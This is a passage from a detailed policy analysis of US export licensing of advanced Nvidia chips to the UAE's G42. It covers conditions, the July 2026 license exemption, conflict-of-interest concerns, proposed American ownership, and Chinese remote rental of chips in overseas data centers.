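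The October licenses did not cover G42 or other Emirati companies. A US official said BIS issued the licenses after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest in the United States, and that the timing of further licenses would depend partly on how those plans developed. Emirati investment in a Texas data center, for example, may benefit the United States, but it does not show who will use the chips in Abu Dhabi.

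It was also unclear that autumn whether G42 would be allowed to run its own chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said in May that American companies would operate the data centers. A few weeks after the trip, he told lawmakers that allies could buy AI chips if an approved American company ran the data center and another approved American operator ran the cloud service. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the chips, which left room for G42 to operate its one-fifth share.

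On November 19, BIS authorized G42 itself to buy up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* listed the same limit for Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, and did not mention an American operator. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) reported that G42 would use the chips to serve large cloud companies, developers of AI agents, and users in energy, health care and the analysis of maps and satellite data. G42 would presumably have to screen some of these customers.

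G42's license covered about a third of the 100,000 chips a year in the draft deal. Talal Al Kaissi, the G42 executive who had negotiated with the Commerce Department, told Semafor that the campus would need many more. Yet because a GB300 is at least twice as powerful as an H100, the license exceeded, in computing power, the basic quota that the Diffusion Rule would have given the entire UAE through 2027.

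### What is known of the conditions

BIS did not publish the security and reporting requirements. Hawkins's *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* reports that people familiar with the approvals declined to describe the requirements to Bloomberg, saying only that the agreements with the two governments included terms against passing sensitive technology to adversaries. The Commerce Department said BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that some details were still open when it announced the approval.

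One condition, the limit on Chinese remote access that Just Security described, is known in outline. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether it covered foreign subsidiaries and the running of finished models, two possible gaps in Microsoft's contract with G42.

G42 has said more about its safeguards than BIS has. In a press release, G42 (2025) said that a compliance system it designed, the Regulated Technology Environment, would govern the chips, and that the system was "approved under" Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. This could mean that BIS inspected the system and made it part of the license, or that G42 designed it to follow published guidance. The Commerce Department's statement does not mention the system. By April 2026 the State Department was calling the system "already operational", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks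 After Joint Meeting* (2026).

G42 also promised a "common operating picture", a monitoring system that would show US officials how its chips were being used. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says the system would use cryptography to track every job on the cluster and check in real time that only authorized users had access. If it works, US officials would no longer have to rely on G42's word about who is using the cluster, but a Chinese company could still pass as an authorized user by signing up through a convincing shell company.

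The system may not have existed when G42 got its license. In November 2025, G42 wrote that the license "builds on a common operating picture", but in April 2026 the State Department said G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" one. The embassy now describes it as a pilot. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's top economic official, praised the plan to Congress in February 2026 and called it voluntary. Its voluntary status is also a weakness, because BIS can punish a company for breaking a license condition but not for abandoning a voluntary project.

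In February 2026, G42 announced an "Assurance Compute Framework" for Pax Silica, a State Department program to secure the AI supply chain. Senate Banking Democrats objected that the company was helping to write the standards by which Washington would judge it. A supplier of a security system can reasonably propose how to test it. The objection would have less force if BIS published its own requirements, so that people could compare G42's framework with them.

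### How many chips arrived

On May 8, 2026, nearly six months after the authorization, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that "the first batch of advanced chips has been delivered". The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) does not give the number of chips. The South China Morning Post identified the chips as Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, the generation that includes the GB300.

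Al Otaiba did not say who had received them. Microsoft had held a license for GB300s since September, so some chips could have been for American companies, but Just Security understood that the batch went to G42. It found that G42 received no chips beyond this batch before July 14, 2026, when BIS ended the license requirement for approved Emirati companies.

G42 therefore had about two months to show how it handled the new chips under the license conditions. That is too short to build much of a compliance record, and a new cluster may spend most of that time in installation and testing. Anything BIS learned about G42 from the November license probably came from the preparations.

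### The argument over the deal

Sacks made the main strategic case. He wrote in May 2025 that China was catching up fast in chips and that the country that built its "partner ecosystem" fastest would win. In October he said that Trump's policy "boxes China out of the Middle East" and that Biden's had pushed the region toward China. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), a favorable analysis of the November approvals, called the approach "Compute Diplomacy" and the approvals a regulatory precedent.

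The available evidence suggested that Huawei had little chance of replacing Nvidia in Abu Dhabi. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering customers in the UAE a few thousand of its Ascend 910B chips, an older model, plus remote access to better systems in China, but had attracted little interest. The draft deal with Washington was for 500,000 far more powerful chips a year. Some Trump officials concluded from Huawei's small offer that the company had little capacity to compete. Biden officials had concluded the same, and Winter-Levy noted that Huawei did not appear to have built any data center abroad with its own advanced AI chips.

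Sacks could answer that Huawei would improve, and that it would later have a harder time winning over a country that had already built its systems on American chips. This is a good reason to sell the UAE some chips, but it doesn't explain why the United States had to agree on the quantities before the security terms.

Supporters of the deal responded to concerns about chip diversion by saying, correctly, that large server racks are easy to count. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks that hold 72 chips and weigh more than a ton, so G42's 35,000 chips would fill about 490 racks, which an inspector could count in a day.

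Critics worried at least as much about remote access. Hawkins and colleagues reported that China hawks in Washington feared Beijing could acquire chips from the UAE or use them through the cloud. They also reported that in May it was unclear whether the administration would restrict the training of Chinese models there. Supporters' best answer was that American companies would run most of the chips and had their own reasons to keep Chinese military users out. That argument is much stronger for the 400,000 chips a year planned for US-run sites than for the 100,000 planned for G42.

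Some administration officials also thought the United States had struck a poor bargain. At one point before Trump's trip, the plan had been to approve about 100,000 chips a year for the UAE. When the number grew to 500,000, these officials felt Washington had not received enough in return on China, and that the May accord lacked detailed security conditions. Others doubted that such a large site should be built outside the United States at all.

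The critics' other main argument was G42's record. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, asked for "scrutiny and verifiable guardrails" before any more agreements. In its response to the missile-software report that October, FDD also raised the possibility of revoking existing licenses. American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle held those licenses at the time, so revoking them would mainly have hurt companies that nobody had accused of wrongdoing.

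The delays and the smaller first license suggest that the critics had some effect. Lutnick said in May that the campus came with "strong security guarantees" (The National, *Trump AI diplomacy*, 2025), but six months later his department was still working on the requirements for G42.

### The World Liberty stake

In 2025, US officials had to use their judgment to decide how many chips to allow G42, which conditions to set and whether the company had earned the chips. Because the conditions were secret, the public had to trust those officials. In January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42's chairman had bought a large stake in a company belonging to President Trump's family.

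The company is World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency business that Trump and his sons launched in 2024 with Steve Witkoff, later Trump's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons. According to the Senate Banking Democrats' staff report, which relies mostly on press investigations, Sheikh Tahnoon signed a deal for 49 percent of the company four days before Trump's inauguration. Aryam Investment 1, a company associated with Tahnoon, agreed to pay about $500 million. At least $187 million reportedly went to Trump family entities up front, and at least $31 million to the Witkoff family.

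The deal connected World Liberty to G42's management as well as its chairman. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board. A third G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser while keeping his job at G42.

In May 2025, World Liberty announced a second deal. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, would invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin. Each USD1 token is designed to be worth one dollar. The issuer holds a dollar's worth of reserves for each token and can keep the interest. At 4 percent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year. Bloomberg estimated that the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million of that.

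The staff report lists ten policy actions that benefited the UAE after the first deal. They include the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule, the preliminary chip agreement, the November authorization, the clearance of G42's investment in the chip company Cerebras, a $1.4 billion arms sale and Trump's pardon of Binance's founder. The report says this raises "the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme, although its cover refers to "Trump family corruption" as a fact.

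The staff report contains no response from the White House, World Liberty or G42. Trump told reporters in February 2026 that he had not known about the investment and that his sons were handling the business.

The list shows that the UAE got much of what it wanted, but the order of events does not prove that the investment was the reason. Several of the decisions have other plausible explanations. Nvidia and Oracle wanted the Diffusion Rule gone, and its withdrawal affected most of the world. Humain, which the staff report does not connect with World Liberty, received the same number of chips as G42 on the same day. Sheikh Tahnoon also waited ten months for a license that covered about a third of one year's planned supply, which would be a slow and partial return if he was paying for chips.

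None of this removes the conflict of interest. Officials working for Trump were deciding whether to trust a company whose chairman had made Trump's family much richer, and for most of that time neither Congress nor the public knew about the stake. Their favorable view of G42 may have been correct, but it is weaker evidence than the same view from officials with no such connection.

The problem would be most serious if G42 broke the rules, because BIS would have to investigate a company whose chief executive had joined the board of the president's family business. A junior official who found a suspicious customer might reasonably wonder whether reporting it would be welcome. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, could review how BIS handled G42's license without answering to the White House.

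## License-free chips for G42, from July 2026

On July 10, 2026, two months after G42 received its first batch of advanced AI chips, BIS stopped requiring a license to send it more.

BIS moved the UAE out of country groups D:3 and D:4, which are for countries that raise weapons concerns, and into the favored group A:5. Separately, it drew up a list of organizations in the UAE that can receive AI chips without a license. For most A:5 countries, BIS enforces the license requirement on AI chips only if the buyer or its parent has its headquarters in China or another embargoed country. But BIS wrote in the Federal Register that it would keep enforcing the requirement for the UAE, except when every recipient is on the list.

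The law firm Covington's briefing *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that the license requirement for the most powerful chips formally applies worldwide, but BIS chooses not to enforce it in most places.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Other sensitive goods under a special exception | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license | Yes | None |
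| G42 and Core42 | No license | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No license | Yes | None |
| MGX | License, with favorable review | No | None |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | License, unless BIS adds them to the list | No, unless BIS adds them | None |

The special exception, called Strategic Trade Authorization, covers military items, some satellites and goods useful in fields such as desalination and nuclear power. G42 does not get this exception. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, another law firm's analysis, points out that BIS has to approve recipients by name, correcting some press coverage that described all these goods as license-free for the whole country.

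BIS extended the approval to the American companies' subsidiaries, but for G42 it named only Core42, G42 Cloud Technology and the holding company. Khazna, which builds and leases G42's data centers, isn't on the list. It can presumably still lease space to an approved company, because a landlord does not receive the chips, but it would probably need a license to buy its own chips.

The promise about MGX, an investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, is hard to explain from the text. BIS did not say why it singled out the firm or what the firm would do with servers.

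### Controls that remain

Approval does not exempt G42 from part 744 of BIS's regulations, which restricts exports by recipient and intended use. This part includes the Entity List, so G42 cannot pass a server to Huawei without a license. Chip sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also still require a license, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes.

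The exporter has to do much of the checking. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) advised companies to verify that the recipients are on the list and to keep reviewing how the goods are used. A server maker can check the list in a minute, but reviewing use is much harder once the machines are running in someone else's data center.

Some of Part 744's restrictions on the UAE ended on July 10. While the country was in group D:4, BIS restricted exports of otherwise uncontrolled items there if they were for certain rockets or drones with a range of at least 300 kilometers. It also limited how Americans could support such projects. Goods on BIS's missile technology list still need some form of authorization. Relaxing these rules is awkward given the allegation that G42 supplied software for Chinese missiles, but the restrictions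 on China itself did not change.

### Who approves the next company

A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to tell the applicant.

An ordinary license application can go to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Any of them can recommend denial, and if they disagree with Commerce they can appeal to a committee of officials from several departments and eventually to the president. Under the new procedure, Defense and Energy have no stated role, and State has only a right to be consulted. Defense is the more serious omission, because some Pentagon officials doubted in 2024 that G42 would fully separate from China. The Secretary of Commerce could still ask for the Pentagon's view, but doesn't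 have to.

An approval also covers more than a license normally does. The rule does not limit how many chips approved companies can get or require them to report to BIS on how they use the chips. BIS promised to consider "compliance capabilities and track record", but it wrote this about applicants for the special exception. It gave no test for applicants who only want chips.

BIS expects the whole change to result in about 50 fewer license applications a year, for all kinds of goods, and estimates the paperwork savings at $950. The number of applications is small, but each one gave BIS a chance to refuse or set conditions, and a single chip license could cover tens of thousands of processors.

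It is unclear which departments agreed to the original list. In an August 19 letter (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026), House Democrats Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks asked whether State, Energy and Defense had signed off or Commerce had acted alone, and what the UAE had changed in its conduct toward China. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had told Kamlager-Dove in July that he had not discussed the UAE controls with the president's family or with World Liberty Financial, the Trump family company in which Sheikh Tahnoon bought a stake. According to the letter, he did not answer when she asked whether Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had.

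### The stated reasons

BIS gave the UAE's help in the war with Iran as one of its main reasons for easing export controls. Its press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), cited the country's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for US interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also linked the decision to the UAE's growing role in Washington's Iran strategy and to revenue for American technology companies.

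The Emiratis had made this connection themselves. The Jerusalem Post, summarizing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Sheikh Tahnoon and other officials went directly to the White House after the operation began. They used India as a model because it had gained trade benefits after becoming a major defense partner in 2016.

The UAE's help against Iran may well deserve a reward, and it is evidence that the country will take risks alongside the United States. It is much weaker evidence that the UAE would keep American technology from leaking to China, because the UAE regards Iran as a threat and China as a trading partner.

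BIS acknowledged that smugglers could try to exploit the UAE's ports and its new status. It wrote that the country is a regional leader in controlling trade in sensitive goods, and it presented the work of a US export control officer stationed there with local authorities as the protection against smuggling.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, disputed this in an August 5 letter to Lutnick (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She wrote that the UAE is the only A:5 country outside all four international groups that coordinate export controls, and that it has not tried to join any. The rule's country table supports her on membership, since it marks the UAE under A:5 but under none of the four groups. The UAE's lack of membership also weakens the comparison with India, which had joined three of the groups by the time BIS moved it to A:5 in 2018.

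But membership doesn't prove good behavior. Russia belongs to three of the groups and China to one, and BIS has to use footnotes to exclude them from its favored lists. The stronger objection is that BIS has published no assessment of how well Emirati controls work.

Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* reported that the administration ignored warnings from career officials at the Commerce Department, citing three former officials with knowledge of the internal reports and two other people. These sources are reasonably good evidence that the warnings existed, but the reports are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they described actual leaks from data centers or the UAE's older problem with smuggled goods.

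Warren also quoted a Wall Street Journal report that communications intercepted by the United States indicated China hoped to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology and AI algorithms. This doesn't show that G42 cooperated or that China stole anything. But a Chinese plan to steal from G42's partners would be dangerous even if G42's managers were sincere about siding with the United States over China.

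### What Washington got in return

According to BIS, the UAE promised to match its chip purchases with investment in American AI infrastructure. The 2025 framework already included matching investment, so this may not have been much of a new concession. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia. The two governments may have agreed on terms in private, and Kamlager-Dove and Meeks asked Lutnick for the text of any such agreements.

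Just Security also argues that Washington gave up leverage. When G42 needed a license for each large purchase, the administration could delay one shipment until G42 handled the previous one better. Other governments will want the same privileges. Saudi Arabia's Humain has an obvious complaint, because it received the same license as G42 in November 2025 but is not on the new list.

Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire, who led the Biden White House's policy on chip exports, as warning that the decision would worsen the chip shortage, slow AI development in the United States and create a back door for China. His point about the shortage is plausible as long as manufacturers cannot meet demand, because every chip that goes to Abu Dhabi is one that an American data center cannot buy. BIS says the rule works "without compromising U.S. digital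 infrastructure buildout", but it did not set a cap or a priority for American buyers to ensure this.

Warren overstated what G42 received by writing that it could now get AI chips "and other sensitive U.S. technology" without a license. The company's approval covers only advanced computing items. Kamlager-Dove and Meeks wrote that countries in D:3 and D:4 face US arms embargoes, but that describes countries in D:5. These mistakes do not affect the main objection, which is that BIS gave up control over the most valuable items first and has not yet explained how it judged the risk.

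Another complaint concerns conflict of interest. On the day BIS announced the rule, Warren pointed to World Liberty in the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026). At a hearing in February, Jacob Helberg of the State Department had rejected the suggestion that the investment bought access, saying the administration wanted to export AI chips anyway. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that he also told lawmakers G42's ties to China had been severed, to the best of his knowledge, after thorough due diligence. No one has published the results of that due diligence.

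### Chinese cloud customers after the licenses

Just Security's most serious claim is that the limits on Chinese remote access ended along with the licenses. Il Foglio also reported that the regulations do not stop foreign clients from renting computing power there.

The rule could still limit Chinese customers, though in a different form, because a shipment is license-free only if the ultimate consignee and "all end users" are approved. ByteDance, for example, is not on the approved list. If renting a chip makes a company an end user, G42 could not import chips license-free for ByteDance to use over the internet.

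This reading is probably wrong. BIS uses an existing definition of the end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the exported item, and a cloud customer uses a chip without receiving it. BIS has also generally treated renting out computing power as a service, not an export of the hardware.

The broader reading, which counts each cloud customer as an end user, would also make the rule nearly useless. Microsoft and Amazon rent computing power to many businesses, and every hospital and bank that used the new chips in Abu Dhabi would have to be on BIS's list, which has only ten commercial entries. BIS is unlikely to have approved several of the world's largest cloud companies on terms that would prevent them from selling cloud services.

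The phrase still limits what G42 can do with the hardware. Suppose a Chinese AI developer has a subsidiary in Dubai:

- If G42 sells the subsidiary ten racks of GB300s, it needs a license, both because the buyer isn't on the list and because its parent is Chinese. This is true even if the racks never leave the UAE.
- If G42 keeps the racks in its own data center and the developer's engineers log in from Shenzhen, G42 is still the one that received the chips. The shipment probably stays license-free.
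- If the subsidiary leases a locked hall full of G42's servers for three years and runs them with its own staff, the answer is less clear. BIS could reasonably argue that it had received them.

Remote rental matters most here. Renting to the developer could still be illegal if it were working for China's military or intelligence services, because part 744 restricts some support for them, but G42 would first have to find out who the developer was working for.

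The license conditions on the chips that arrived in May have probably lapsed too, because under BIS's general licensing rules, a buyer is no longer bound by a license's conditions once the same items can be exported to it without a license. Just Security's account of G42's position appears to be correct.

The same reasoning applies to the American companies, though this has attracted less attention. Under the 2025 draft deal, they would receive four times as many chips as G42. Microsoft is now on the approved list, so it presumably no longer has to follow the reported limits on Chinese users and staff in its 2024 license. The American companies may have kept such restrictions voluntarily, but the law no longer seems to require them.

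None of the critics has identified a Chinese company that rents G42's new chips. Before July, accepting such a customer would have violated G42's license, but now G42 may be able to do so without breaking any US rule.

### The safeguards G42 says it will keep

Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, replied to the critics on July 19. He wanted to correct "inaccurate" commentary, according to Combs's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026). He said the UAE's new status would not lead the company to relax its security and compliance measures, which were built with help from the US government and Microsoft. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國升級阿聯酋出口地位 Core42稱強化AI供應鏈安全* (2026), he also called the physical and digital security a gold standard.

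He has good reasons to mean it. G42 will need BIS's approval again in April 2027, and a scandal before then could cut off a supply of chips that it cannot replace. The company has already paid for the systems, so switching them off would save relatively little.

Customer screening is different, because G42 loses business every time it turns someone away. Al Kaissi's assurance does not specify which customers Core42 will refuse. Semafor's earlier article *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* quoted a G42 spokesperson as saying the company's safeguards were "built specifically to meet and exceed license conditions". With those conditions gone, G42 can decide how much of the system to keep, except where Microsoft's private contract or general US law still applies.

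If G42 relaxed its screening, BIS would have to find out through inspections, intelligence or a tip. Il Foglio describes the change as a shift from approval in advance to checks on users and sites by US officials in the Emirates. Those officials could count racks fairly easily, but without license conditions it is unclear what right they would have to see G42's customer records. There may also be too few of them. Five days after the announcement, The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) reported that the head of BIS thought the agency's enforcement staff was too small.

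### The April 2027 deadline

G42's and Core42's approvals expire automatically on April 6, 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date, they will have to apply again to stay on the list.

BIS did not define "U.S. companies". The phrase could refer to companies that are incorporated in the United States, headquartered there, majority American-owned or some combination of these. Elsewhere in its regulations, BIS treats any company organized under US law as a "U.S. person", no matter who owns it. Sheikh Tahnoon could put G42 inside a new Delaware company, keep all the shares and still meet that test. The section of the list for American firms uses a different term, "U.S.-headquartered", which a company with only a mailing address in Delaware might not satisfy.

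The Jerusalem Post, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Emirati officials told people G42 planned to become a US company owned mainly by American investors. The rule does not require this change.

Under the binding text, the two approvals expire on April 6 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Unlike the explanation, the text does not mention becoming American. BIS could therefore extend the approvals even if G42 had changed nothing, or let them lapse even if it had reorganized completely. A company that missed the deadline could also use the same 30-day procedure as any other applicant, and the Secretary of Commerce would decide.

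This makes the deadline less strict than it looks, but it still matters. G42 is trying to finance and build a five-gigawatt campus, and lenders will not want to depend on a permission that lasts nine months. TNW argues that American ownership attracts G42 because it is the only arrangement that would not need renewing. That overstates the case, since BIS could always change the list, but cutting off a company with large American shareholders would probably be harder politically.

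In the meantime, G42 can buy as many chips as suppliers will sell it. At the 2025 draft deal's rate of 100,000 a year, it would have received about 75,000 by the deadline. If its approval lapsed, the rule would not require G42 to return chips it already had. Washington would still have leverage because G42 would need spare parts and newer chips, but the threat of refusing more chips weakens as G42's stock grows.

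### Talks on selling G42

Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported on September 4, 2026 that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. According to TNW's account of the article, the executives were also considering a new entity in the United States. A G42 representative said the company did not comment on confidential discussions.

Two days before, Bloomberg had reported separate talks about raising billions of dollars from outside investors. On September 7, *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital* (Valecha, 2026) described both sets of talks as early-stage, with no final decisions. The reports did not name a buyer or give a price.

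The American firms Microsoft and Silver Lake already own shares in G42, but neither controls it. Selling a majority stake would be a much larger step and might be difficult. The buyer would take over a company that is central to the UAE's national plans and has data centers within range of Iranian missiles. The buyer would also have to find out whether the allegations about G42's past dealings with China were true, since it might face the consequences.

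### Benefits of American ownership

BIS already claims authority over American chips wherever they are, and it can fine a foreign company or cut it off from US exports. American incorporation would make that authority easier to use, because the government could demand documents from a US head office and courts could more easily reach the company's directors and bank accounts. Just Security accepts that the planned change would give Washington more oversight of G42's operations.

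It could also close a gap in the law on know-how. American companies and citizens need permission to support certain missile work in China even when they use no American technology. If G42 had been an American company when it allegedly supplied flight software to Huawei, it might have needed a license even for software written entirely in Abu Dhabi, provided it knew what the software was for.

But the result depends on which company becomes American. BIS treats an American company's foreign branches as part of it, but normally treats a separately incorporated foreign subsidiary as a foreign company. If G42 put a Delaware holding company on top and left its Emirati subsidiaries to own the chips and sign the customer contracts, much of the business would still count as foreign. More of it would count as American if G42 moved the operating companies themselves.

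Audits would depend mainly on who controlled G42. A single American owner with 51 percent of the votes could replace Peng Xiao, appoint a new compliance chief and order an inspection of the customer records. Many investors who together held a majority might be unable to do any of this. If five American funds each held 11 percent and Sheikh Tahnoon's companies held the remaining 45 percent, Americans would own most of G42, but he would still be by far the largest shareholder and might well choose its managers. The purchase contract could also give him a veto over important decisions.

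There is some reason to check whether any reorganization would satisfy the words "U.S. companies" while leaving Sheikh Tahnoon in charge. When G42 promised to give up its Chinese investments, management of the fund that held them went to Lunate, another part of his business empire.

Liability is a stronger argument for a large American buyer. A company like Microsoft has far more to lose in the United States than G42, so its managers would have reason to prevent violations, though perhaps also to keep quiet about them. But corporate law can protect a parent from a subsidiary's debts and fines, unless the parent took part in the wrongdoing or guaranteed the subsidiary's obligations. Before renewing the approval, BIS could require the American parent to accept responsibility in writing.

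### The limits of American ownership

After a sale, the chips would remain in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati government would still control the police, the electricity supply, building permits and residence visas for foreign staff. If the government ordered a data center to admit its officials or hand over customer data, employees there would have to choose between Emirati law and instructions from an American head office. Sheikh Tahnoon could also remain national security adviser after selling all his shares in G42.

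Most of the staff would probably stay too, because replacing them would be expensive and slow. A bribed technician could copy a file just as easily under an American owner.

An American-owned G42 would still want paying customers, and American ownership would not in itself prohibit it from renting chips to Chinese ones. BIS could restore the limit on such rentals before April 2027 by making it a condition of renewal, along with access to customer records for US inspectors. It could impose both conditions whether or not Americans owned G42.

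## Chinese customers and rented chips, up to the 2026 draft rule

In November 2026, before G42's April 2027 deadline, BIS restricted the rental of advanced chips to Chinese customers at data centers outside the United States, apparently including G42's. Until then, a Chinese company could usually rent American chips in another country without anyone breaking US export law.

### Why rentals escaped export law

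Export law controls the transfer of goods, software and technology, and renting chips normally transfers none of them. For example, a developer in Shanghai could rent 1,000 Nvidia chips in Jakarta, upload its own program and training data, run the chips for several weeks, and download the trained model. The chips stay in Jakarta, where the operator may have received them legally.

The most valuable result is the finished model, and US law doesn't stop the developer from taking it home. BIS never enforced its one export control on model weights and deleted it in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

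In January 2009, BIS advised that supplying computing power through a cloud service was not subject to its regulations. It reaffirmed this in 2014, as another law firm, Wiley, explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took a similar view of foreigners using ordinary commercial software on an American server, provided they could not download it.

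This was a sensible position in 2009. Most people who rented servers wanted to host a website or run a company's accounts, and requiring a license for each foreign customer would have badly hurt an ordinary business. The position became a problem once computing power was scarce and a few months of it could produce an advanced AI model.

### What the older controls covered

Some rentals were already risky for the supplier. BIS (2025) warned in a May 13 policy statement that access to advanced chips for training AI models could help China's military intelligence or its weapons of mass destruction programs, and that some activities might therefore need a license. One example in Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* is a sale to a data center that the seller knows will train models for a company headquartered in China. According to A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion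 Rule Rescinded*, the statement also covered support by American citizens and companies and, unlike earlier guidance, mentioned foreign cloud providers.

But a Chinese customer alone did not trigger the requirement. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes two steps. If a model was being trained for a Chinese company, the supplier had to treat that as a warning sign and investigate. It then needed a license only if it had "knowledge" that the model was for a military-intelligence or weapons use. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by ignoring evidence. Still, the supplier would usually not have needed a license if the customer was training a general-purpose chatbot, even if the Chinese military later found the chatbot useful.

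The rule on purchases was stricter. Since November 2023, anyone selling advanced chips to a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company has needed a license. BIS repeated this on May 31, 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), after companies asked whether the requirement was still in force.

Some of them had apparently assumed that it was not. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* relayed a South China Morning Post report that Chinese AI companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. A single anonymous source estimated that they had bought hundreds of thousands. That estimate does not include chips they rented.

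Tom's Hardware described the guidance as closing a loophole, but BIS presented the requirement as about two and a half years old. If BIS is right, many of those sales may have been illegal. Even so, data centers could keep using chips they had received without a license until BIS said otherwise, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026).

### Chinese companies in Southeast Asian data centers

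The clearest public case of a Chinese company renting chips abroad is in Indonesia. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecom company Indosat had bought 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 systems, about 2,300 chips in total, and put them in a Jakarta data center. The customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai company that wanted to use the chips for AI in finance and drug discovery. Indosat bought the racks from Aivres, a California server company partly owned by Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List.

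Each transaction was apparently legal at the time. The chips went to an Indonesian company, and exporting them to Indonesia did not require a license. INF Tech received only a service. The arrangement would have been a problem if INF Tech had been working for China's military or intelligence services, but INF Tech denied doing military research.

In June 2025 the Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March with suitcases full of hard drives. The drives held training data that would have taken months to send over the internet. The engineers' employer, which the Journal did not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips, or about 2,400 chips if each server held the usual eight. The engineers built their models on those servers and carried the results home.

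The employer had first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. When the data center asked it to use a Malaysian company instead, it registered one with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. The rental was probably legal, but the customer would have looked Malaysian to anyone who checked only its name and directors.

The legal position of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is less settled. US officials suspect it of passing on Nvidia chips, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). In October 2026 it was building a large data center in Kota Tinggi, Malaysia. Investigators looking at such a company have to establish whether Chinese customers used the chips remotely or took possession of them, because before November 2026 remote use was usually legal and taking possession was not.

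### No documented case in the UAE

There appears to be no documented case of a Chinese company renting advanced American chips from G42 or any other operator in the UAE. Just Security warned in July 2026 that the limits on Chinese remote access had ended, but gave no example of a Chinese customer taking advantage of this.

This is only mild evidence that it has not happened. The Indonesian and Malaysian rentals became public because people told reporters about them, and neither would have shown up in customs records. G42 also received its first batch of the new chips only in May 2026, so there has been little time for a rental to happen and become public.

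### Moved chips and rented chips

A host with 100,000 advanced chips could ship 2 percent of them to a rival country, or it could rent 20 percent of them to a company from that country.

| | 2% shipped onward | 20% rented out |
|---|---|---|
| Chips the rival can use | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Chips still in the racks | 98,000 | 100,000 |
| Result of a count | 2,000 missing | Nothing wrong |
| Time for a training job that needs 5,000 chip-years | 30 months | 3 months |
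| How the host can end the rival's use | Get the chips back, which is unlikely | Cancel the contract |

The inspector who counts the racks would catch the smaller leak and miss the one that gave the rival ten times as many chips.

The rental doesn't always provide more computing in total. If the rival runs the 2,000 chips for four years, it gets 8,000 chip-years, the same as 20,000 rented chips provide in just under five months. But speed matters a great deal in AI. A model that takes two and a half years to train on 2,000 chips would be badly out of date when finished, so a developer would much rather train it on 20,000 chips in three months.

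Renting has one advantage for the United States, because an operator can close a customer's account in minutes, while Washington has little hope of recovering a server once it is in Shenzhen. This is the best argument for allowing some supervised rentals to Chinese companies instead of banning them, but it holds only if someone knows who the customers are.

### How customer screening works

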